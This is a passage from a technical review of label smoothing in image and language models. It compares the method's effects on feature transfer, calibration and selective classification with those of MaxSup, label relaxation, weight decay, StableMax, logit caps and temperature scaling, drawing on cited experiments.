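Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested whether gains on ImageNet carry over to other image datasets. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses, froze the networks, and fitted a linear classifier on the features for each of eight new datasets. They also measured class separation on ImageNet, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between features of the same class to the average cosine distance between all features. A value of 1 means that all features of the same class point in the same direction.

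| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Transfer to car models | Transfer to pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Squared-logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Smoothing lowered transfer accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, by 5.5 points on cars but by less than a point on scene photographs. The exception was the pets dataset, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. The squared-logit penalty separated the classes more strongly than smoothing did, and its features transferred worse.

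Differences in transfer between losses could have causes other than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied separation within a single loss, a softmax on cosine similarities, by changing its temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 and transfer accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% by a temperature of 0.04 and then stayed flat, while transfer kept getting worse.

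The damage mostly disappears when every layer is fine-tuned on the new task. Networks pretrained with one-hot labels then averaged 86.2%, and those pretrained with smoothing averaged 86.3%. This is likely because the losses produced similar representations except in roughly the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially. Zhou and colleagues likewise found no harm when they fine-tuned a pretrained network to label every pixel of an image. It scored 42.1% after one-hot pretraining and 42.4% after smoothing.

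Zhou and colleagues also compared the frozen features of networks trained with smoothing and with their own method, MaxSup, which penalizes the largest logit instead of the correct class's logit. The table gives the average cosine distance between training images of the same ImageNet class, and the accuracy of linear classifiers on new datasets.

| Pretraining | Within-class distance | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Flowers | Food | Pets |
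|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.311 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 91.0% | 72.4% | 92.3% |
| Smoothing | 0.263 | 71.3% | 64.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% | 92.0% |
| MaxSup | 0.293 | 73.9% | 67.3% | 88.8% | 70.9% | 92.9% |

MaxSup recovers about half or more of the lost accuracy on each dataset, but one-hot features are still best on four of the five. The loss also depends on how carefully one fits the linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues first reported 81.4% for one-hot features and 74.6% for smoothed ones. With a wider search over the classifier's regularization, these rose to 91.7% and 90.1%, and the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6.

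Class separation alone doesn't predict transfer either. MaxSup had higher class separation than label smoothing (0.519 versus 0.469), yet its features transferred better. It kept more variation within each class and spread the classes further apart.

### Collapse as a gain in accuracy and as a loss of information

Guo and colleagues think smoothing improves accuracy partly because it spaces the classes symmetrically, making them as separable as possible. They regard very tight clusters as a sign of overfitting. Müller, Kornblith and their colleagues regard the same tightening as a loss of information. These views are compatible because they concern different uses of the features.

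Kornblith and colleagues tested both uses. Besides the transfer experiments, they replaced the last layer of each ImageNet network with a new one, trained on 40,000 validation images to predict the same 1,000 classes. The one-hot features did worst on this task, and features with more class separation did substantially better. They describe the more separated features as "overfit" to the training classes rather than to the training images.

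The evidence that greater class separation loses information is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found that transfer got steadily worse as they increased separation within one loss function. Squared error gave by far the most separation but no significant accuracy gain on ImageNet. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet's clusters tightened visibly on CIFAR-10 while its accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, smoothing increased both tightness and symmetry, so the lower test error can't be credited to symmetry alone.

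Compact classes also help a network reject images that belong to none of the training classes, a task that doesn't need detail within a class. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SmoothOperator*, on photographs of birds, aircraft and cars. They trained networks with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes other images away. Adding smoothing raised the chance that a known image scored above an unknown one by 1.8 to 3.1 points in four of six tests and lowered it slightly in the other two.

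They prove that smoothing weakens the pull of each image towards its own class in these losses. Their method therefore smooths less for images that are close to a competing class and more for images that are already distinct from other classes. This made the classes more compact in 11 of 12 settings and spread them further apart in all 12. Smoothing in ordinary cross-entropy also weakens the pull towards the correct class, but it tightens the clusters because the pull stops at the same logit gap for every image.

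## Does smoothing make a model's confidence more reliable?

Smoothing usually improves calibration, bringing a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but worsens ranking, making its confidence less reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Confidence can also be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as when a model gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. Papers use "overconfident" for both poor calibration and poor separation, so some can report that smoothing reduces overconfidence while others report that smoothing causes it.

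### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n_b$ of the n predictions in bin b, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 24 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.05 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

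In 2019, Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by one constant T, chosen to improve calibration.

| Task | One-hot labels | One-hot labels, then temperature scaling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English-to-German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

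Smoothing removed between half and five sixths of the error, and temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks. The comparison on ImageNet may be unfair to smoothing, because Müller and colleagues tuned α only a little there. But each new α requires training the network again, while trying another T takes almost no computation.

Smoothing improves calibration even though it biases the probabilities. A network that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would be underconfident by α(p − 1/K), where p is the true probability that its prediction is correct. At the ImageNet network's accuracy of 80.9%, this would give an ECE of 0.081, worse than the 0.071 of one-hot training. The measured ECE with smoothing is only 0.035, probably because the downward bias partly cancels the network's overconfidence on new images. If so, the best α depends on how overconfident the network would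 be without smoothing, and smoothing a network that is already well calibrated could make its calibration worse.

In translation, calibration also affects the output, because the search for the best translation multiplies the model's word probabilities together. But temperature scaling the model trained on one-hot labels closed only part of its BLEU gap with the smoothed model, so better calibration explains only part of smoothing's gain. Rescaling the smoothed model's logits made both its calibration and its translations worse.

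In 2025, Zhou and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.260 with one-hot labels and 0.158 with smoothing, although both networks misclassified about 36% of the images. (The 0.158 comes from the paper's table; its text gives 0.174.) Smoothing reduced ECE by about 40%, but it was still higher than the one-hot ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images.

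### Rejecting the least certain answers

Selective classification tests the ranking. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person, such as a doctor or a driver. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 4 of them wrong, its coverage is 40% and its risk is 1%. With a good ranking, risk stays low at high coverage.

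In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024, revised 2025), Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They changed only α between training runs and left out Mixup and CutMix, which also alter the labels. They measured confidence as the largest softmax probability.

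Networks trained with label smoothing made slightly fewer mistakes than those trained on one-hot labels when they had to answer every case. As coverage (the share of cases answered) fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse, and a larger α widened the gap. On ImageNet with a risk limit of 1%, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage, because even its most confident answers were wrong more than 1% of the time.

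In one street scene, both the one-hot and the smoothed network labelled part of a sidewalk as road. The one-hot network was much less certain there than in most of the image, while the smoothed network was extremely confident. A car that slows down only when its vision system is unsure would get no warning from the smoothed network.

Xia and colleagues also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on the sketches. The table gives each network's error rate on the 10% of the mixed images for which its confidence was highest.

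| Labels | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| α = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches. Of each ResNet-50's 9,088 answers, 168 were wrong with one-hot labels, 470 with α = 0.1 and 905 with α = 0.3. The transformer gave 125, 260 and 548 wrong answers, respectively.

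The same thing happened on CIFAR-100 and in a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With smoothing, the review network made fewer mistakes overall but more among its most confident answers. On two small tables of customer data, the effect was weaker, even with α = 0.6. Xia and colleagues think this is because the networks could fit that data more easily.

Smoothing may also explain why some accurate image classifiers did badly in earlier surveys of selective classification. Xia and colleagues found that many of those models, including EfficientNet and Swin Transformer, were trained with smoothing, though the models' papers sometimes didn't mention it. The surveys can't separate the effect of smoothing from the rest of the training recipe, so the controlled runs are better evidence.

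*probly*, the 2026 work on uncertainty, reports the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the accepted answers as the share of rejected answers rises from zero towards one. Each value is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | One-hot | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Label relaxation | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.914 |
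| CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing tripled the average error, from 0.7% to 2.1%. Label relaxation did less harm. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, so the ImageNet row is a less direct test of smoothing than the runs by Xia and colleagues. Temperature scaling also lowered the ImageNet figure, which is possible because dividing the logits by a constant changes some images' top probabilities more than others'. Better calibration by any method doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

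The *probly* benchmark also tests two other uses of confidence, with mixed results. The first is detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the chance that the network was more uncertain about such an image than about a normal one, from 0.87 to 0.77 for images similar to the training data and from 0.91 to 0.83 for very different ones. On ImageNet, smoothing made no difference. The second is choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next. Smoothing raised the average accuracy reached this way from 95.9% to 97.1% on one tabular dataset and by less than half a percentage point on two others.

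Smoothing therefore reduces overconfidence only in the sense of calibration. It lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers, but not enough on the wrong ones, so a user who trusts only the most confident answers gets more mistakes than with one-hot labels.

### Why the ranking gets worse

Smoothing shouldn't affect the ranking if the model fits its targets perfectly, because the smoothed probabilities are in the same order as the true ones. Xia and colleagues argue that real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and that smoothing affects the two groups differently.

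Their argument uses the gradient of smoothing's penalty on the largest logit, which is α(1 − 1/K) for a right prediction and −α/K for a wrong one. If the prediction is wrong with probability e, the average is

$$\alpha(1 - e) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Smoothing therefore lowers the largest logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right. The α/K term is the same for every logit, so it doesn't affect the softmax.

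Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two images the same confidence, but its prediction has a 0.05 probability of being wrong for one and 0.6 for the other. At α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.095 to the top logit of the safer prediction and 0.040 to that of the riskier one. The safer prediction therefore loses more confidence and can end up ranked below the riskier one.

This compares two gradients at a single moment in training and doesn't prove how the finished networks will differ, so Xia and colleagues also checked the logits on images outside the training set. Among a smoothed ResNet-50's predictions with the same softmax confidence, the wrong ones had larger top logits than the right ones. With one-hot labels, the two groups had similar top logits. The other networks showed the same pattern less clearly.

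Logit clustering probably adds to the problem. A very large logit gap suggests an easy image when a model is trained on one-hot labels, but smoothing brings easy and fairly hard training images near the same target gap, leaving less difference in confidence to rank them by.

A negative α should reverse the uneven push, but Xia and colleagues couldn't make training stable enough to test this. They also failed to reproduce Wei and colleagues' experiments with negative smoothing. They suspect training is unstable because the loss has no minimum when α is negative.

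### Normalizing the logits after training

The larger top logits on wrong answers also suggest a repair. Softmax ignores how large the top logits are, but logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, uses this information. It leaves the trained network alone and replaces the softmax confidence with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar z)}{\Big(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\Big)^{1/p}}$$

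where $\bar z$ is the image's average logit. Xia and colleagues chose p from the whole numbers 1 to 8, using separate validation images.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and p = 5. One image has a top logit of 9.1 and all its other logits are 0. A second has a top logit of 11, a rival class at 8.64 and zeros elsewhere. Softmax gives both predictions a probability of 0.90. The normalized score is about 1.00 for the first image and 0.95 for the second, because the rival logit adds to the denominator. If wrong answers tend to have large top logits at a given softmax confidence, this score ranks them lower.

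The score changes only which answers the system accepts, since the predicted class stays the same. It brought the smoothed networks close to the one-hot networks in selective classification, and the smoothed networks kept their lower error at full coverage. It barely improved the one-hot networks, as one would expect if their top logits carry no extra information about mistakes.

Xia and colleagues also prove that, for positive logits, adding the same constant to every logit lowers the score. They subtract the average logit, which cancels such a shift, so the theorem doesn't cover the method as they use it. In their networks the average logit was already close to zero, and the effect came from the few largest logits, as in the example above.

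In another street scene, a large mislabelled area still had high confidence after normalization, with both kinds of training. The method also needs labelled validation data to choose p, and its score is not a probability, so it doesn't help calibration.

### MaxSup and misclassified examples

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the treatment of mistakes during training instead. They split smoothing's penalty, which is α times the amount by which the correct logit $z_y$ exceeds the average logit, into two sums:

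$$\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k < z_y}(z_y - z_k)}_{\text{regularization}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k > z_y}(z_k - z_y)}_{\text{error amplification}}$$

The regularization sum penalizes the correct logit's lead over the logits below it. The error amplification sum is zero when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the sum lowers the loss as the logits above the correct one move further ahead of it.

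Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for horse. At α = 0.1, the regularization sum is 0.033 and the error amplification sum is 0.067. The total penalty is the first minus the second, or −0.033, so smoothing slightly lowers the loss for this mistake.

MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, penalizes the largest logit instead of the correct one:

$$\alpha\Big(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Big)$$

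The penalty for the misclassified cat is then 0.167, the same as for a cat picture with logits 3, 1 and 0. When a prediction is right, MaxSup and smoothing are identical, so they have the same target gap.

The term "error amplification" can be misleading about the full loss, because at any α below 1 smoothing still corrects mistakes on training examples, only more slowly. For the misclassified cat, gradient descent acting directly on the logits with a small step size η would reduce dog's lead by 1.73η per step with one-hot labels, 1.63η with smoothing and 1.83η with MaxSup. In general, smoothing lowers the reduction per step by αη, and MaxSup raises it by the same amount.

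Most of the slowdown comes from the regularization sum, not the error amplification sum. With 1,000 classes, α = 0.1 and one wrong class scoring above the correct one, the regularization sum accounts for 0.0998 of the 0.1 slowdown and error amplification for 0.0002. The regularization sum pushes the correct logit down even when the prediction is wrong, which Zhou and colleagues list as a separate flaw. MaxSup's main change is therefore to push down the leading wrong logit instead of the correct one.

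To see which part of the penalty helps, they trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with each part alone.

| Penalty added to the one-hot loss | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Regularization only | 75.98% |
| Error amplification only | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

Regularization alone gave the whole gain from smoothing, and error amplification alone lowered accuracy. But error amplification does less harm inside smoothing than the table suggests. For the run with error amplification alone, Zhou and colleagues divided the sum by the number of wrong classes ahead of the correct one instead of by K. With one such class, the term is 1,000 times stronger than it is in smoothing. Removing error amplification from smoothing raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

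MaxSup's accuracy advantage over smoothing is better established. In repeated runs of DeiT-Small, with α rising during training, accuracy averaged 74.39% with one-hot labels, 76.08% with smoothing and 76.49% with MaxSup, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.19 points. MaxSup also beat smoothing by 0.2 to 0.8 points with all four convolutional networks tested, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

MaxSup's effect on confidence is less clear. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 0.145, against 0.158 for smoothing, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the smoothed result. Its average one-hot loss on those images was 1.77, close to the 1.82 of one-hot training and well above smoothing's 1.48, so smoothing gave the correct class a higher log-probability on average.

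MaxSup should improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, because it pushes the largest logit down equally hard whether the prediction is right or wrong. This removes the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blame for the poor ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested MaxSup's accuracy, features and calibration but not selective classification. Measuring risk and coverage for MaxSup networks on ImageNet would show whether the imbalance is the cause.

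## How does smoothing compare with other ways to limit logits?

MaxSup is a small change to label smoothing that penalizes the largest logit instead of the correct class's logit. Some other methods also move the minimum of the loss, as smoothing does. Weight decay and ⊥Grad instead act on the weights, higher precision changes the arithmetic, and temperature scaling changes only the finished model's output.

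The last column of this table describes a linear classifier after very long training on separable data. Several of its entries follow from the form of the loss rather than from experiments.

| Method | What it changes | Do logits keep growing? | Can the gradient vanish? | Solution it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels alone | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Maximum margin |
| Label smoothing | Loss minimum | No | Only at the target | Clustered logits |
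| Squared-logit penalty | Loss minimum | No | Only at the target | Clustered logits |
| Entropy penalty | Loss minimum | No | Yes, far above the target | Clustered logits, loosely |
| Label relaxation | Loss minimum | Not past the tolerated range | Yes, by design | Maximum margin, with weak weight decay |
| Weight decay | Weights | Until the two forces balance | Yes, if it is weak | Maximum margin, if it is weak |
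| ⊥Grad | Weight updates | Much less | Yes, if the gaps get large | As with some amount of weight decay |
| Training temperature | Scale of the logits in the loss | Yes | Yes, but later | Maximum margin |
| Higher precision | Arithmetic | Yes | Yes, but later | Maximum margin |
| StableMax | Softmax function | Yes | Yes, but much later | A compromise over all examples |
| Logit cap | Range of the softmax's inputs | Only before the cap | Yes | Maximum margin |
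| Temperature scaling | Output after training | Not affected | Not affected | Whatever training found |

### Squared-logit and entropy penalties

The squared-logit penalty adds β times the sum of the squared logits to the one-hot loss. The entropy penalty subtracts β times the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which lowers the loss for less certain predictions. Beck and colleagues group both with label smoothing because all three give each example a finite best logit.

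For the entropy penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives a simple condition on the target gap g, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class:

$$p_y\, g = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, an entropy penalty with weight β gives a target logit gap of about 1/β. This gap is 10 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.05. A gap of 20 is above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so a weak entropy penalty doesn't rule out softmax collapse.

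The methods differ most in how strongly they pull back an example whose logit gap has overshot the target. The next table shows the gradient on the correct logit for ten classes, with each method's strength chosen to give a target gap of 4.51 (α = 0.1 for smoothing, β = 0.011 for the squared penalty and β = 0.24 for the entropy penalty).

| Logit gap | Label smoothing | Squared-logit penalty | Entropy penalty |
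|---|---|---|---|
| 4.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.068 | +0.098 | +0.009 |
| 10 | +0.090 | +0.199 | +0.0006 |
| 20 | +0.090 | +0.399 | +0.00000007 |

The gradient of the squared penalty keeps growing the further an example overshoots its target, while the gradient from smoothing levels off. The entropy penalty's gradient shrinks toward zero, because a nearly certain prediction has almost no entropy left and widening the logit gap further barely changes it. An example that a large step pushes far past the target can therefore stay there. With two classes, the entropy penalty also stops being convex in the logit once the gap exceeds about 1.5, so Beck and colleagues' proofs for convex penalties don't cover it.

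The squared penalty also fixes the overall level of the logits, which smoothing does not constrain. Puli and colleagues found that its stronger pull helped reduce reliance on shortcuts, but Kornblith and colleagues found that it produced less transferable features than smoothing.

### Label relaxation

Smoothing raises the loss of a confident correct prediction even when the confidence is deserved. If a photograph unmistakably shows a cat, a prediction of 0.98 is better than 0.93, but at α = 0.1 with three classes smoothing pushes it down to 0.93. Label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier introduced in 2021, replaces the single smoothed target with a set of acceptable ones. Any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total of at most α has zero loss. Otherwise, the loss is the distance to the nearest acceptable distribution:

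$$L = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{p_y} + \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-p_y} \qquad \text{if } p_y < 1-\alpha$$

For the cat picture with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the nearest acceptable distribution at α = 0.1 is 0.9, 0.073 and 0.027. The loss is 0.013, and gradient descent raises the cat logit. Doubling the logits reduces this loss to exactly zero but increases the label-smoothing loss.

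In label relaxation, the nearest target distribution divides α among the wrong classes in the same proportions as the model's prediction, so the loss doesn't push the wrong logits towards equality. Relaxation should therefore keep more of the detail that smoothing erases, such as how much a particular poodle resembles a tench.

Relaxation also leads to a different solution from smoothing, which used only the small, constant feature in the earlier example with four points and two features. At α = 0.1, the relaxation loss is zero when every signed logit is at least log 9, or about 2.2. Many weight vectors satisfy that, and a very weak weight decay selects the shortest, which is the maximum-margin solution scaled to that threshold. Its logits are 2.2 and 10.9.

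Two benchmarks from 2026 compare the methods, and Hüllermeier is an author of both. In *probly*, which used a strength of 0.1 for each, relaxation matched one-hot training at rejecting uncertain answers on ImageNet and did better than smoothing on CIFAR-10. It also detected unfamiliar images better than smoothing on CIFAR-10, but worse than one-hot training. With relaxation, the network had a 0.81 chance of being more uncertain about an unfamiliar image than a normal one when the unfamiliar image resembled the training data, and a 0.88 chance when it was very different. On ImageNet, relaxation made almost no difference.

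Smoothing did better than relaxation at choosing which examples people should label next. On the dataset where smoothing had helped most, a set of handwritten letters, relaxation reached an average accuracy of 74.4%, against 97.1% with smoothing. Its accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs, so training probably failed in some of them. On the two other datasets, relaxation was less than a point behind smoothing.

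On human preference data, Hanselle and colleagues found an error of 48.3% with relaxation, almost the same as with smoothing. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with four other robustness methods plus either smoothing or relaxation, and tested them on corrupted images. Over five runs, the combination with smoothing had an error of 16.2% and a calibration error of 0.035, against 17.8% and 0.075 with relaxation. They tuned each combination separately, so the other four methods may account for part of the gap.

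### Weight decay and ⊥Grad

Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same line on which naive loss minimization grows them. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why grokking is still delayed with weight decay. At first, larger weights lower the classification loss by more than they raise the weight penalty, so the logits grow. The updates that change the network's answers take over only when these two effects balance. In their modular addition tests, stronger weight decay shortened the delay up to a point, but a coefficient of 8 kept the network from generalizing fully.

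They also trained networks on 200 MNIST digits after multiplying the initial weights by 100. Nearly every example was in softmax collapse from the start, and without weight decay the networks stayed there. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the share of collapsed examples fell below 100% and test accuracy rose sharply.

An L1 penalty on the weights is less reliable. Naive loss minimization makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, but an L1 penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount, which can be too little to offset the growth of the largest.

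Weight decay and smoothing both limit the logits, but neither can replace the other. Hanselle and colleagues compare them in linear models with squared error, where smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − α. Weight decay, a penalty of strength γ on the squared weights, instead multiplies the weight along a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + γ). With γ = 0.25, a direction with variance 4 keeps 94% of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps half. Using both methods gives solutions that neither can reach alone. The result doesn't carry over exactly to cross-entropy, but it is a reason to tune the two together.

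⊥Grad removes the part of each update that would rescale the weights, so every step is perpendicular to the weight vector. Under plain gradient descent, the vector therefore never gets shorter, and it lengthens only slightly if the steps are small. Training stops when the gradient is parallel to the weight vector. That is also the condition for a stationary point of the one-hot loss plus some amount of weight decay, so the length of the initial weight vector replaces the weight decay coefficient. By this argument, the scale of the initial weights still matters, although Prieto and colleagues present ⊥Grad as having nothing to tune.

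### Costs on ordinary tasks

A training temperature, higher precision and StableMax only delay softmax collapse, because the loss still has no minimum at finite logits. Prieto and colleagues also found that a plain reimplementation of PyTorch's log-softmax kept models learning after the computed loss had reached exactly zero, apparently because of how PyTorch derives its gradients.

StableMax changes the softmax function itself, so it can affect tasks where softmax collapse was never a problem. Prieto and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 on three image datasets and with GPT-2 Small on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The WikiText figures are top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct token is among the model's five most likely predictions.

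| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.17% | 59.98% | 69.33% | 60.48% |
| StableMax in the loss | 87.01% | 60.63% | 65.87% | 51.85% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22% | 62.69% | 68.95% | 59.64% |

⊥Grad lowered accuracy by less than a point on ImageNet and WikiText and raised it by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. StableMax lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on WikiText but caused no measurable drop on the CIFAR datasets. The differences on ImageNet and WikiText are many times larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the softmax in GPT-2's attention layers, but not in the loss, lowered accuracy by 2 points.

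The number of classes probably explains the pattern for StableMax. If the correct logit is +a and every wrong logit is −a, StableMax needs a = 29 to give the correct class a probability of 0.99 with 10 classes, 98 with 100, 313 with 1,000 and about 2,230 with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Softmax needs between 3.4 and 7.7 over the same range. The baselines used weight decay, which works against logits as large as those StableMax needs.

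StableMax also weights examples differently from softmax. With two classes, an example with a logit of 10 gets about three times as much gradient as one with a logit of 15. This ratio stays roughly the same as all the logits grow, whereas under softmax it keeps rising.

### Logit caps in language models

A logit cap squeezes each logit into a fixed range before the softmax. A common form is

$$\tilde z = c \tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{c}\right)$$

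which leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps all of them between −c and c. Google's Gemma 2 language models (2024) apply it to their final logits with c = 30.

A cap of 30 allows a logit gap of up to 60, far above the 32-bit threshold for softmax collapse, so it prevents extreme logits but not collapse. The raw logits can still grow, and the cap passes on less of the gradient as they do, only 1% at a raw logit of 90. A much lower cap would make confident predictions impossible in a large vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a cap of 5 limits any token's probability to 0.31.

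Unlike smoothing, a high cap doesn't bias the probabilities. That bias matters more for a model that writes by sampling than for one that searches for the best translation. A language model that fits its smoothed targets exactly at α = 0.1 spreads a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. If it samples directly from its output, about one token in ten will be random, and only 12% of 20-token passages will have no random tokens. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, or subtracting the bias before sampling, removes most of these errors.

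### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling after training doesn't change the weights, so it can't affect accuracy, features or logit growth. It fits one number on labelled examples outside the training set. Vector scaling, a more flexible version, fits a multiplier and an offset for each class, or 2,000 numbers for ImageNet. In *probly*, vector scaling ranked ImageNet predictions worse than a single temperature did, with an average accuracy on accepted answers of 0.887 against 0.914.

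On ImageNet, a single temperature slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar images, from 0.78 to 0.79 for similar images and from 0.78 to 0.80 for very different ones. When the model chose which examples people should label, the temperature lowered average accuracy by 1.3 to 2 points on all three datasets, possibly because fitting the temperature used labels that the model could otherwise have trained on.

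### Choosing α

The exact value of α often matters little if accuracy is the only concern, because α mainly sets the length of the weights. Beck and colleagues also tested data with noise from a Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. The direction of the weights depended more on α as extreme values became more frequent, so it is worth searching a wider range of α for datasets with many outliers.

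α affects both the scale of the logits and the bias in the probabilities, so its value should depend on how the probabilities will be used. Hanselle and colleagues tried strengths from 0.005 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and kept only those up to 0.079, based on the loss on validation images with one-hot labels. This loss penalizes the bias from smoothing, so it favours a small α. Selecting by accuracy or calibration could support a larger one. On the two-class preference data, their range was 0.045 to 0.231.

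Comparing strengths after short runs can be misleading. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, Hanselle and colleagues ranked networks trained with one-hot labels, smoothing or Mixup after 20 epochs and after 180. The two rankings were nearly reversed (correlation −0.8). A fixed long schedule also distorts the comparison, because one-hot networks get worse after their best point. Mixup's advantage was 7.2 points after 180 epochs but 1.9 when each run stopped at its own best length.

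The usual α of 0.1 is a reasonable starting value when there are many classes. With two or three classes, the correct class's target probability is worth checking, since implementations differ. Strong weight decay already limits the logits, so a smaller α is appropriate. With very large vocabularies, an α below about 0.003 does not keep the target gap under the 32-bit threshold.

If the only aim is calibration, applying temperature scaling to a model trained on one-hot labels takes less compute than several training runs with smoothing. If the system must withhold its least certain answers, one-hot labels or label relaxation are better to start with. One-hot labels are also safer when other people will reuse the frozen features. For long training on small algorithmic tasks, ⊥Grad or tuned weight decay has done better than smoothing, and a more accurate loss computation is worth adding because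 it doesn't change the objective.
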